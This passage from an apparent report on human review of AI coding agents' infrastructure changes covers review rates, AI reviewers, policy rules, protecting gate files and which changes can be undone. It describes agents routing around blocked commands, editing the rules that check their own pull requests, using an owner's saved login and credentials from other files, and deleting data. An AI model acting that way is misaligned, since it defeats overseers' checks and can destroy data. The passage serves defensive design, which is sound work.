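Soualhi and Suleiman also compared 2,232 changes of all kinds from contributors with no formal connection to the project. Maintainers or others reviewed 82.7% of the people's changes and 63.6% of the agents'. After adjusting for size, tests and the project's popularity, the odds of review were 63.7% lower for agents. (Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't, so this corresponds to a difference of about 19 percentage points in the review rate.)

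Unreviewed edits to workflow files deserve particular attention because these files contain the automatic checks. If an agent changes a check and its pull request then passes, the pass is weak evidence that the change is safe. Soualhi and Suleiman warn that an attacker could also use unreviewed workflow edits to run code inside a project's build system.

The figures probably understate how much control people exercised. The data contain only merged changes, so they leave out any agent work that a maintainer reviewed and rejected. A maintainer may also read a change carefully and merge it without commenting, as with the silent approvals that Gön and colleagues studied. An agent with its own account may look like an outside contributor even if a maintainer assigned the task and read the result.

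The study is observational, so the matching can't rule out other differences between the changes, such as how hard they were to judge. The agents date from mid-2025 and are much weaker than today's. Companies that enforce approval before merging wouldn't have these silent merges, although their reviewers could still approve changes without actually reviewing them.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports similar results for changes that people made with AI help. Of the merged changes, 79.0% had no outside review or comment. Developers with little ownership of the code got their changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, while purely human changes showed the opposite pattern. A cautious project would give these developers' AI-assisted changes more scrutiny, since the people who know the code least are also least likely to notice an AI's mistake.

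### Thinner reviews in AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues measured how much reviewers write and what share of changes they review in GitHub projects from 224 organizations, mainly AI developers. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the period up to June 2026. The share of changes that got a human review stayed at about 80% for changes without traces of AI. It was typically 8 percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors may explain it.

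By June 2026, reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per 1,000 lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Meanwhile, regular contributors increased the amount of code they submitted by a median of 183%. If reviewers had kept writing the same number of comments, that growth alone would have reduced the rate to about 35% of its early 2024 level. So reviewers may be doing roughly as much reviewing as before, spread over nearly three times as much code.

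Bodkin and colleagues looked separately at 42 accounts that used automation to get at least 300 pull requests merged in a single quarter. People reviewed fewer than 30% of these accounts' changes in the latest data, down from about 50% in early 2024. The rate fell less, to about 40%, in projects that were active throughout.

### Do people still refuse agents' changes?

Barrak and colleagues, whose data include refused as well as merged pull requests, provide the best evidence that infrastructure review is not just a formality. Within the same repository, maintainers merged changes from disclosed agents 8.4 percentage points less often than changes from people. For silent agents, whose work appears under another name, the difference was 2.1 points. Controlling for the type of change did not shrink either gap.

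Merge rates need to be compared within repositories, because developers tend to use silent agents in projects that merge most changes anyway, including those written by people. The overall rates, 87.4% for silent agents' changes and 78.9% for people's, therefore make it look as if agents have an easier time getting changes merged.

Disclosed agents may do worse because maintainers examine a change more closely when they can see that an agent wrote it. Or developers who submit an agent's work under their own names may have improved it or discarded the bad attempts first. GitHub's Copilot agent shows the same pattern. Maintainers merged 86.6% of its changes when a developer submitted them and 70.3% when the agent opened the pull request itself.

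A lower merge rate is still weak evidence that reviewers read changes carefully. Barrak and colleagues could find no reason for about three quarters of the unmerged changes from disclosed agents, and found an explicit rejection by a maintainer in only about 6%. They also examined 60 unmerged agent changes by hand, choosing types that maintainers merged less often. Only four had been closed with a comment about the work being AI-generated. Twelve had been replaced by another pull request, so an unmerged change was not always a refused one.

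These results and Soualhi and Suleiman's can both be true. A busy maintainer might quickly close the agents' changes that look unpromising and merge the ones that look good, without reading either in detail. Agents would then have a lower merge rate, and many of their merged changes would have no review.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year.

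| | From | To |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09, and the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This resembles the workload example, where the number of harmful changes caught levels off as the queue grows.

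The company also let more changes skip human review. Changes that got a written comment remained slow. The slowest tenth took about 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. Average speed recovered because fewer changes went through human review. By the end, almost a third of all changes had none.

Reviewers at the company don't seem to have trusted AI's work more than people's. He and colleagues compared AI-labeled changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, controlling for their size. The AI-labeled changes were just as likely to get a human review, drew about 9% more comments and spent about 20% longer in review. Human attention declined across all changes, which suggests that the volume of changes caused the decline, rather than a bias in favor of AI.

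He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but the share of changes that were not merged rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have refused more changes, or authors may have abandoned more of what their agents produced.

### What flat revert rates show

In the workload example, doubling the number of changes from 30 to 60 raises the share of all changes that are harmful and get past review from 0.6% to 1.1%. If thinner review had let through many more faults at the company, developers should have had to undo more changes, but the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier one declined slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair their AI-labeled changes soon after merging them. Developers were 5 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging these changes than after other changes, but they were also 5 points more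 likely to open a new feature, so they were probably busier overall.

One explanation is that the AI's changes were safer than people's, or that the AI reviewers caught what people no longer did. Another is that human review had never caught many faults at the company, as the survey suggests was true at Google, so little detection was lost. The second explanation would be reassuring about quality at the company, but bad news for anyone who relies on review to stop a harmful change.

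It is also possible that faults increased without raising the revert rate. Developers revert a change when they notice a fault, trace it to that change, and find it easier to undo the change than to fix the fault. An unnecessary permission causes no visible trouble, so nobody reverts it. Reverting the encryption edit that replaced a database would not restore the lost records.

Even if the rate of reverts stays flat, their number can rise as developers make more changes. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose about 1.4 times while pull requests rose 1.8 times. Customers are affected by the number of outages, whatever share of changes caused them.

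He and colleagues seem right to conclude only that there is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They can't rule out defects, incidents or maintenance problems that their measures miss. The company also offered unusually favorable conditions for AI, with no limits on spending and many new repositories. Most of its work was application code, so we can learn little from the results about rare but irreversible infrastructure failures.

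The revert rate also doesn't show who has real authority over the decisions. A company whose agents made every decision well would have a low revert rate even if nobody examined those decisions.

Salesforce, a large business software company, saw signs of the same overload. *Scaling Code Reviews*, by Appajodu and Boyapati, reports that the amount of code there grew by about 30% and that pull requests regularly exceeded 20 files and 1,000 lines. Review took longer each quarter overall, but the time spent on the largest changes stopped rising and sometimes fell. Appajodu and Boyapati took this as a sign that reviewers were no longer engaging with those changes. At the careful pace of 200 lines an hour from Kemerer and Paulk's study, reviewing a 1,000-line change would take five hours.

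Their article presents Prizm, a review tool Salesforce built for itself, so they have an interest in describing the old process as broken. They also don't publish the review times or any count of faults. Still, falling review time on the largest changes is a useful warning sign, and other companies could easily look for it in their own records.

### Saving attention for risky changes

The obvious response to the workload problem is to spend review time on the changes most likely to be harmful. Suppose the team with 240 changes a day could pick out 24 that contained 80% of the harmful ones. If it read only those, it would have 22.5 minutes for each and would miss 1.8 harmful changes a day, instead of the 4.1 it misses by skimming all 240. The selection doesn't have to be very good. Reading 24 changes properly catches more harmful changes than skimming all 240 if those 24 contain more than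 about 18% of the harmful ones. A random 24 would contain about 10%, so the team would do slightly worse than by skimming.

Soualhi and Suleiman suggest using file location to decide which changes need review. A project would turn off automatic merging for any change that touches workflow or infrastructure folders, and require approval from someone other than the author. This is easy to enforce with GitHub's existing settings. But it wouldn't save any time for a team whose repository contains only infrastructure code.

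Barrak and colleagues sort by type of change instead. They suggest that changes to the settings of existing resources are promising candidates for delegation to agents, while creating, extending, migrating or removing infrastructure calls for targeted checks. They chose their criteria after seeing the results and call them exploratory. The encryption edit shows the danger of sorting this way, because it changes a setting on an existing resource and so would get the least review. A team would do better to sort changes by the effects listed in the plan, and have a person review every plan that would destroy a database.

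Any fixed rule for choosing which changes to review also reveals which ones nobody reads. An agent trying to get something past the reviewers could exploit this, though it hardly matters for honest mistakes. Reading a few of the remaining changes at random would make such an attempt riskier for the agent and help the team estimate how often its sorting fails.

### Smaller changes

So far, agents seem to be making larger pull requests, even though they can easily divide their work into small ones, which are easier to understand. At He and colleagues' company, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.

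If an agent splits a 240-line change into eight changes of 30 lines, the reviewer still has to read 240 lines, and she has to give eight approvals instead of one. Each request can have a single purpose and a short plan, so an unexpected deletion is easier to notice. But she may no longer see how the parts fit together, which matters most for permissions that are harmless separately and dangerous in combination, so she also needs to see the combined plan.

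### Letting review set the pace

A company can also limit how many changes its agents may propose. With 540 reviewer-minutes a day and 18 minutes per change, the limit would be 30 a day. The direct downside is that less work gets done, since waiting doesn't make an agent perform worse.

A limit on the number of pull requests should also cover their size, because agents may otherwise put more into each one. Another version lets each agent have only a few requests open at a time, so that it can't propose more until somebody deals with the earlier ones. This adjusts automatically when reviewers are away, but unlike a daily limit, it rewards rubber-stamping, because a reviewer who approves everything in seconds immediately gets more to approve.

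Soualhi and Suleiman recommend that projects flag or reject agents' changes that contain no application code. In their data, between 18% and 25% of the agents' merged changes altered only things like documentation, tests or lists of dependencies, and ordinary bots already do some of this work more cheaply. Taken literally, the rule would also apply to changes that contain only infrastructure code, so an infrastructure team would have to adapt it.

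He and colleagues say that companies should plan reviewing capacity as carefully as output, though they don't propose a limit. They recommend setting targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking the code that nobody reads any more. The company they studied had a public target for merged pull requests, so a reviewer who slowed down to read properly would have lowered the number her managers were watching.

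Bodkin and colleagues go further and propose comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it at short notice and without help from AI. If they can't, the organization would have to pause any release that depends on that work until they can.

The auditors need to examine only a sample of contributions. If the people responsible would fail on a quarter of all contributions, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of exposing at least one failure, and reaching the same chance takes 90 audits if they would fail on only 5%. Bodkin and colleagues designed the audits for companies that develop advanced AI, and nobody has tried them yet. An infrastructure team could try a simpler version by asking approvers, a day after they accept a change, what it did and why they accepted it.

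All these limits have drawbacks, and the workload example gives a rough idea of when they are worth accepting. Holding the agents to 30 changes a day instead of 240 means 210 fewer changes and about four fewer harmful ones missed in review. The limit is therefore worthwhile if the average harmful change does more damage than about 53 ordinary changes are worth. If the typical harm is a mislabeled server, the company loses by slowing its agents down. If it is a deleted customer database, or an agent with more access than anyone intended, the company would probably gain from the limit even if it never had an incident that showed the limit was needed.

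## Can automated reviewers and written rules stand in for human reading?

A company that doesn't want to slow its agents down can let software do some of the reading. An AI reviewer can examine every change, a program can enforce written rules, and a sorting step can send people only the riskiest changes. At the company that doubled its output, AI was reviewing most pull requests by April 2026.

### How AI reviewers work

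The simplest AI reviewer is a language model that receives the diff and returns comments. Newer reviewers are agents with their own copy of the repository, so they can look up how the rest of the code uses a changed line. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested reviewers of this kind. Each received a change with its title and description, could search and run the code, and wrote a list of findings with the most severe first. On average, the reviewers used about 75% of their steps to read and search and 8% to run code.

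OpenAI trained a reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms, so they accepted that it would find somewhat fewer bugs in exchange for more reliable comments. They want it to report findings that maximize

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

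where the C terms are the cost that a correct finding saves, the cost of checking the finding, and the extra damage from a false alarm.

An infrastructure team might want a different balance. Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking a finding takes 10 minutes and a false alarm wastes 5 more. A suspicion that is 30% likely to be right, about a bug that would lose the team 20 minutes, scores 6 − 10 − 3.5 = −7.5, so the reviewer should not report it. A suspicion that is only 1% likely to be right, about a deleted database that would lose the team 100,000 minutes, scores about 985. A reviewer that reports only what it is fairly sure of will be pleasant to work with, but it may fail to report an unlikely disaster. Trębacz and colleagues let teams adjust the balance through written instructions.

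### How many bugs do they find?

At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely, and 46% of those comments led to a change, compared with 53% for pull requests by people. These figures measure how often a comment is worth acting on, not how many bugs the reviewer missed, and a reviewer whose comments are mostly useful can still miss most bugs. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, found that 78% of the comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist were useful, although it detected only 8.1% of the known defects.

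An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before the merge. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a retrospective check found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. All of these bugs had got past the company's existing checks, so catching a third would have been a real gain. But Anthropic sells the reviewer, and it doesn't give the number of incidents or say how many false alarms came with the correct findings. A correct comment also prevents an incident only if somebody acts on it.

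Yang and colleagues provide the best outside test, although most of them work at Microsoft, which sells AI review tools. They collected 1,000 changes from open-source projects, each with a bug that people had confirmed and fixed. Reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the rest were found later. An AI reviewer got credit if the bug was among its top five findings.

| Model | Bugs that people caught before the merge | Bugs that came to light later |
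| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |

The best result, averaged over both columns, rose from 47.7% to 71.9% between February and July 2026. A review by Opus 5 cost about $3 and took about ten minutes.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and Opus 5 together would have caught 82.1% of the bugs, compared with 50% for people alone. The 50% results from how they built the collection, so it doesn't measure human skill. The 64.2% in the last row is more informative because it covers bugs that were still in the code after the merge.

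Performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large company repositories, partly because only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Infrastructure changes may be more like the company ones, since the encryption edit looks correct unless the reviewer knows Amazon's rule about existing databases. The researchers also caution that results may differ for code that is mostly configuration.

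Their test didn't count false alarms. Opus 5 wrote about six findings and 1,200 words for each change. For 240 changes a day, that would come to some 1,500 findings and 280,000 words, more than three people could read in the nine hours they have. Every change in the test contained a bug, so ordinary changes might produce less. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judged correct code as failing its requirements, which is another reason to expect false alarms. A team that lets such a reviewer block merges will regularly have to override it, and may start doing so out of habit.

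Pereira and colleagues found that the best systems caught only about a third of known defects, and concluded that AI reviewers should assist people rather than decide what gets merged. They used older models, and their simplest reviewers saw only the diff, so the figure is probably too low for today's tools. But Yang and colleagues reached nearly the same conclusion with newer models. They would skip human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences.

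### When author and reviewer make the same mistake

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share m of harmful changes. If their misses are independent, both miss m². If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share is

m² + ρm(1 − m).

If two reviewers each miss 30% of harmful changes and their errors are independent, both would miss the same 9% of harmful changes. That share would rise to 19.5% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5, and to 30% at a correlation of 1, where the second reviewer would add nothing.

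The same applies to an author and a reviewer. If a model writes the encryption edit because it has learned that encryption is an ordinary setting, a fresh copy of the model will probably see nothing wrong with it. The copy could still notice a slip, such as a forgotten case, because slips don't come from a shared false belief. Different models can share false beliefs too, since they learn from much of the same text. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. On one set of tests, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had more errors in common.

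A different model is not necessarily a better reviewer, though. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. A model then reviewed each solution without running it and submitted a final version. The table shows how many final programs were correct.

| Author | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
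| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Claude reviewed its own programs, it repaired three and broke three. When GPT-5.5 reviewed them, it also repaired three but broke 13. The reviewer's ability seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it differed from the author. The problems were short and self-contained, so the results are weak evidence about changes whose danger lies outside the file.

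Song's own experiment used 30 AI-written programs and documents with 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote them plus one by a different model caught 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by the model that wrote them caught 42.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may again have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from mixing models. Song is the only author, and he discarded some of his records because he couldn't confirm where they came from.

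Yang and colleagues found no advantage in using different models. Three combined reviews by one model caught 60.8% of bugs on average, while combined reviews by three different models caught 59.8%. But the changes in their collection date back to 2015, so people probably wrote most of them, and the test can't show whether a model is worse at reviewing its own work.

OpenAI's figures are more direct evidence on this, because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. The reviewer found fewer of the known problems in Codex's code than in people's, especially when it had little time to think, but Trębacz and colleagues consider it similarly effective on both so far. They also watch for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks, though they say there is no clean way to measure this.

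An author can also mislead a reviewer even if the two don't make the same errors. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both said it worked as intended. An AI agent's description of its own change will often sound just as confident. If that description is wrong, it can mislead the AI reviewer and then the person who reads the reviewer's summary.

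For these reasons, an AI reviewer's approval shouldn't count as a second person's approval. GitHub may count a bot's approval toward the required number, so a team can make this mistake without noticing. Anthropic advises its customers not to let the reviewer's findings alone approve or block a change, and to have a person who owns the affected files approve it.

### A rule that refuses to delete a database

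Policy as code needs no judgment at the moment of review, because somebody has already made the decision and written it down. One widely used program for such rules is Open Policy Agent. (Despite its name, it is ordinary software and not an AI agent.) The following rule, in the program's own language, refuses any plan that would delete a production database:

```
package terraform

deny contains msg if {
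  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_db_instance"
  "delete" in r.change.actions
  r.change.before.tags.environment == "production"
  msg := sprintf("%s: deletes a production database", [r.address])
}
```

The pipeline saves Terraform's plan, converts it to JSON and passes it to Open Policy Agent as `input`. The program returns a message for each database that is labelled "production" before the change and whose planned actions include deleting it. Open Policy Agent only returns these messages, so the team has to set up the pipeline to stop when there is one, and to apply the same saved plan that the program checked.

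HCP Terraform runs rules written in Sentinel, HashiCorp's policy language, between the plan and the apply, so the team doesn't have to build that step. Each rule has one of three enforcement levels. An advisory rule only prints a warning, a soft-mandatory rule stops the run unless an authorized person overrides it, and a hard-mandatory rule stops the run until somebody changes the rule or the plan.

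Either tool would stop the encryption edit. Terraform records a replacement as a deletion and a creation, so the rule matches even though the diff contains no deletion. It works equally well on the first plan of the day and the two hundredth, and no confident description can talk it round. But it checks only what its author wrote, and several other routes lead to much the same loss:

- The database has no label, or its label says `Environment` with a capital letter.
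- The database is an Aurora cluster, which Terraform treats as a different type of resource.
- One pull request changes the label to "staging", and a later one deletes the database.
- A change deletes the encryption key, which leaves the database in place but makes its contents unreadable.
- The agent deletes the database by calling Amazon directly, so there is no plan to check.

An agent can find one of these without bad intentions. If the rule blocks its plan, it may try another way to finish the task, as in Grigorev's second-hand story about the blocked `rm -rf` command. The team should therefore send refusals to a person as well as to the agent.

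The team can easily handle missing labels by reversing the rule, so that it blocks every deletion unless the label says the database is for testing. A missing label may then stop a harmless change instead of allowing a harmful one. The team will also need a way to make exceptions, because the safe procedure for encrypting a database also deletes the old one. A person can properly examine an exception that covers one named database on one day.

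### What a machine can prove

Some rules, called invariants, must hold for the whole system no matter what anyone changes. For example, the payments database and the public test server must never be able to exchange traffic. An invariant test checks that the rule still holds after each change or, better, before the change is applied.

The simplest test is to attempt a connection from one machine to the other, and it passes if the attempt fails. This shows only that the ports tested were closed at that moment. A stronger test uses the configured routes, firewall rules and links between networks to calculate whether any combination of them would let traffic through. Amazon's Reachability Analyzer does this without sending any traffic. It examines networks that already exist, so a team would use it in a staging environment to catch a problem before production.

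Invariant tests catch problems that reviewers can miss when they look at changes one at a time. Suppose one pull request links two networks, another adds a route a week later, and a third opens a port. Each might look harmless to the person who approves it, but the third completes a path to the payments database, so an invariant test that forbids such a path fails.

Permissions allow an even stronger check. Amazon's IAM Access Analyzer can translate access policies into logical formulas and hand them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. Let old(r) mean that the current policy allows request r, and new(r) that the proposed policy allows it. To find out whether a change grants anything new, the solver looks for a request where

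new(r) and not old(r)

is true. If it finds one, that request is an example of new access. If it can prove that none exists, the proposed policy allows nothing that the current one forbids. Trying a million requests couldn't establish this, because there are too many possible combinations of user, action, resource and condition. For this question the check is better than a careful reader, and a person can reasonably stop comparing forty lines of permissions by eye.

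An automated check covers only the property it was set up to test. In the earlier example, an agent could already assign an administrator's role to a server, and it then requested permission to start one. The comparison would correctly report the new permission as access to start servers. To discover that the agent could now act as an administrator, someone would have to ask whether it can get those rights through any chain of roles it may assign. Similarly, the network test could prove that no traffic passes directly between two machines, even though they can still exchange data by reading and writing the same storage bucket.

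A proof also depends on its assumptions, which may include that the files match the live system and that only the intended program holds each key. At PocketOS, the agent used a token from another file, which a check of the permissions meant for staging work could have missed.

Teams often write a rule after the incident it would have prevented. Such rules are useful because the same mistakes recur, but they offer little protection against new kinds of failure. An AI agent can widen the coverage by proposing more rules, but it may overlook the same dangers when writing rules as when writing changes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes research in which AI-written tests concentrated on the kinds of errors AI models make and neglected the more varied errors people make.

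### How good does the sorting have to be?

If people read only some of the changes, the result depends on how those changes are chosen. If the team in the workload example spends its 540 minutes on n changes that contain a share s of the H harmful ones, the number it misses is

H × [1 − s × (1 − exp(−540/(15n)))].

With 240 changes a day, H is 4.8. If the team reads only the riskiest 24, it notices 78% of the harmful changes among those 24.

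| Share of harmful changes in the riskiest tenth | Harmful changes nobody reads | Harmful changes read but not noticed | Total missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.24 | 1.02 | 1.26 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.86 | 1.82 |
| 50% | 2.40 | 0.54 | 2.94 |
| 10% (a random choice) | 4.32 | 0.11 | 4.43 |

More careful reading hardly helps when the sorter is mediocre, because most of the misses are in changes that nobody opened. If the sorter is very good, most of the remaining misses are problems that reviewers overlooked in changes they read, so the team would gain more by improving its reviews than by improving the sorter.

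A team can't easily find out which row of the table it is in. Suppose it also reads five of the other 216 changes each day, chosen at random, for 22.5 minutes each, which takes about a fifth of its reviewing time. If the sorter catches 80% of harmful changes, the team will find a missed one about every 58 working days. If the sorter catches only 50%, that falls to about every 23 days. Telling these two rates apart would take many months. Planting changes with known flaws is a faster test, but it covers only the kinds of flaws the team thought of planting.

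Meta uses a language model for this kind of sorting. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that compares each change with lists of safe and risky signs, and approves it without human review only if the system's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Such a score is useful only if somebody has checked how often changes that scored 8 turned out to be harmful. Also, if an agent wrongly takes a change for routine, a sorter built on a similar model may make the same mistake and approve it without human review.

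The sorter should therefore use facts from the plan, such as deletions and new permissions, as well as a model's opinion. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that it should also account for the AI reviewer's weaknesses. The AI reviewer did worse on large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of files, bug fixes, and bugs that weren't visible in the diff. In their comparison, people were better than the AI at noticing code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs. A small change to a database that everything else depends on may deserve a human reader even if the AI reviewer found nothing, because the reasons for concern are outside the diff.

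### Who decides when nobody reads the change?

In this example, people read 24 changes and software settles the other 216. The reviewers keep formal authority over all 240, since anyone can open a change and object. The people who wrote the rules, chose the tests and set the sorter's threshold hold the real authority over the 216.

This arrangement can work well for human control. A team that changes its rules twice a week can spend a morning on each change, which would be impossible with 240 changes a day. A rule can also reflect the judgment of someone who would never see the pull request, such as the engineer who knows what is in the database. To meet Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, somebody also has to understand what the rule fails to cover and accept responsibility for it.

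Authority can also shift between people. If the platform engineers write all the rules, the engineers who run the payments system may lose their say over changes to it. Some authority also passes to suppliers. Yang and colleagues found that when they switched between some models, the newer one caught more bugs overall but missed up to 8.9% that the older one had caught. If the vendor updates the model behind an AI reviewer, the gate may start letting through a kind of mistake it used to stop, even though nobody opened a pull request in the company's own repository. A team can pin the model version and treat each upgrade as a change to the gate.

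### Protecting the gate's own files

A bad change to a rule can do more damage than a bad change to a server, because it can let through every later change of the same kind. Such a change may look trivial. Moving the sorter's threshold from the riskiest tenth to the riskiest twentieth changes one number but removes 12 changes a day from human review. Changes to pipelines, tests, policies and the sorter therefore need stricter approval than ordinary ones.

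The files to protect include those that configure the review itself. Anthropic's reviewer takes its instructions from a file in the repository called `REVIEW.md`, which defines what counts as important and what to skip. An agent tidying up that file could add a folder to the list of things not to report. Some companies also keep the repository's settings, including its merge gate, in Terraform files.

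Soualhi and Suleiman found that agents edit such files often, usually for ordinary reasons such as repairing a failing test run. The worst case is a pull request that changes both the infrastructure and the checks on it. Suppose the deletion rule blocks an agent's plan, and the agent adds an exception to the rule in the same pull request. If the pipeline applies the edited rule, the plan passes. Soualhi and Suleiman call this a circular verification failure.

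To prevent a proposed change from altering the rules used to check it, the team can keep those rules in a separate repository that agents can't write to, and have the pipeline fetch the approved version from there. If the rules have to stay next to the code, the pipeline can read them from the main branch instead of the proposed one. The team can also refuse any pull request that changes both the rules and the infrastructure, so that somebody has to approve the new rule on its own merits before the infrastructure change can go ahead.

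GitHub lets a team name the people who must approve changes to particular folders, in a file called `CODEOWNERS`:

```
/.github/           @example/platform-leads
/policies/          @example/platform-leads
/tests/invariants/  @example/platform-leads
```

If the list of owners is stored in the `.github` folder, the top line protects the list too. GitHub reads the list from the branch that will receive the change, so a pull request can't change its own approvers. The list has no effect unless the merge gate requires the owners' approval, and even then one owner's approval is enough. For the most important rules, a separate repository that requires two approvals is safer.

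Reviewers of a rule change also need to see its effect. The team can keep a collection of dangerous plans, including the encryption edit, and run the proposed rule against all of them. If the new rule allows a plan that the old one blocked, reviewers can see exactly what they would be permitting. Somebody could weaken this collection too, so it needs the same protection as the rules.

A few people's accounts can change the outermost layer, however many layers the team adds. Anthropic tells customers to make sure code owners are people, turn off the option to bypass the gate, and keep the owners' credentials away from agents. Otherwise, an agent running on an owner's laptop could use its own account to open a pull request that weakens a rule, then approve it with the owner's saved login.

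## Which changes can be undone, and what does a staged rollout catch?

Some harmful changes will get past any merge gate, however well a team protects its rules. People can still keep control if they can undo those changes (premise 4). With infrastructure as code, a team can undo many changes by reverting the commit and having the pipeline apply the old files. But a commit holds only a description of the infrastructure, so reverting it won't restore things that a bad change destroyed if the description never contained them.

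### What a revert restores

A revert in Git is a new commit that puts the old lines back. It has no effect on the cloud until the pipeline makes a plan from the restored files and applies it. If the bad change closed a firewall port, applying the plan reopens the port and fixes the problem.

Reverting the encryption edit, however, would leave the company with an empty, unencrypted database. The revert changes `storage_encrypted` from true back to false. Amazon can't add or remove encryption on an existing database, so Terraform would replace the database a second time. If customers had been using the application since the first replacement, the revert would also delete every record they had added.

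The old files may also differ from the old infrastructure. If somebody fixed a setting by hand and never copied the change into the repository, reverting won't restore the fix. If an apply fails halfway, Terraform keeps the changes it has already made, so the live system may match neither the old files nor the new ones.

### Three classes of change

| What undoes the change | Examples | What stays lost |
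| --- | --- | --- |
| Applying the old configuration | Server size, firewall rule, route, application version | Whatever happened while the bad setting was live |
| Restoring a backup | Deleted database or disk, overwritten files | Everything written since the backup |
| Nothing | Published secret, deleted encryption key, data sent out, emails to customers | All of it, though the team can limit further harm |

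Undoing a change by restoring the old configuration can still take a while. Google Cloud reports that on 27 February 2026, a configuration change to the safety filter behind all its Gemini models caused errors for customers. An automatic alert reached engineers after 17 minutes, and they restored the previous configuration and added capacity. The errors lasted just under two hours.

Reversing a setting doesn't always reverse its consequences. An agent that makes a storage bucket public can make it private again ten minutes later, but anyone who copied the files in those ten minutes still has them. Similarly, withdrawing a permission doesn't undo what someone has already done with it. A team that sorts changes by class therefore has to consider both how to restore the setting and what could happen while the change is live.

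A backup is only useful if it survives whatever destroyed the original, and the ones at PocketOS did not. Backups should be kept in a separate account that the agent can't reach, and somebody should have practiced restoring them. With one backup a night, a deletion at a random time loses 12 hours of records on average. Slow damage is worse, because if a change corrupts a few records a day without anyone noticing and the team keeps seven days of backups, every backup contains some of the damage by the eighth day.

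When an agent commits a password to a public repository, reverting the commit leaves the password in the Git history, and rewriting the history doesn't remove it from copies other people have made. The team has to cancel the password and issue a new one. This stops further use of the old password, but can't take back anything an intruder has already read.

Deleting an encryption key is the clearest example of a change that can't be undone. According to AWS's *ScheduleKeyDeletion*, all data encrypted under a deleted key is unrecoverable, with a few exceptions, such as when the key has a replica in another region. Backups encrypted with the same key are lost too.

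### Protections against deletion

Terraform's main protection is the `prevent_destroy` setting, which blocks the destruction of a resource. The setting is in the resource's configuration block and isn't copied to the state file, so removing the whole block also removes the protection. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* warns that Terraform will then destroy the real resource. An agent asked to tidy up unused configuration could easily remove the block. Spacelift, which sells a service for running Terraform, adds that someone can get around the setting by editing the state file directly.

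Another option, `create_before_destroy`, makes Terraform create the replacement before it deletes the original. This shortens the interruption for a web server but doesn't copy records from an old database to its replacement.

Cloud providers can enforce deletion protection themselves. If it is turned on for an Amazon database, Amazon refuses deletion requests whether they come from Terraform, a script or a person, so the protection would still work if an agent removed the configuration block. But anyone allowed to modify the database, including an agent, can usually turn it off. It also protects the database itself but not its contents, so it wouldn't stop a command that empties the tables, which is closer to what happened at Replit.

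A compulsory delay is harder to get around. Amazon deletes an encryption key only after a waiting period of 7 to 30 days, according to AWS's *Schedule key deletion*. The customer chooses the length and can cancel the deletion until the period ends. Applications can't use the key in the meantime, so a mistake with a busy key soon causes errors that people notice. If a key protects only old archives, months may pass before anyone tries to open them, so the waiting period can end before anyone notices the mistake. The web page for deleting a key also shows when it was last used and asks for confirmation, but an agent that calls Amazon's programming interface doesn't go through that page.

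### How a staged rollout works

Backups and delays help after a bad change has reached everything. In a staged rollout, the team tries to find the fault while it affects only a few machines:

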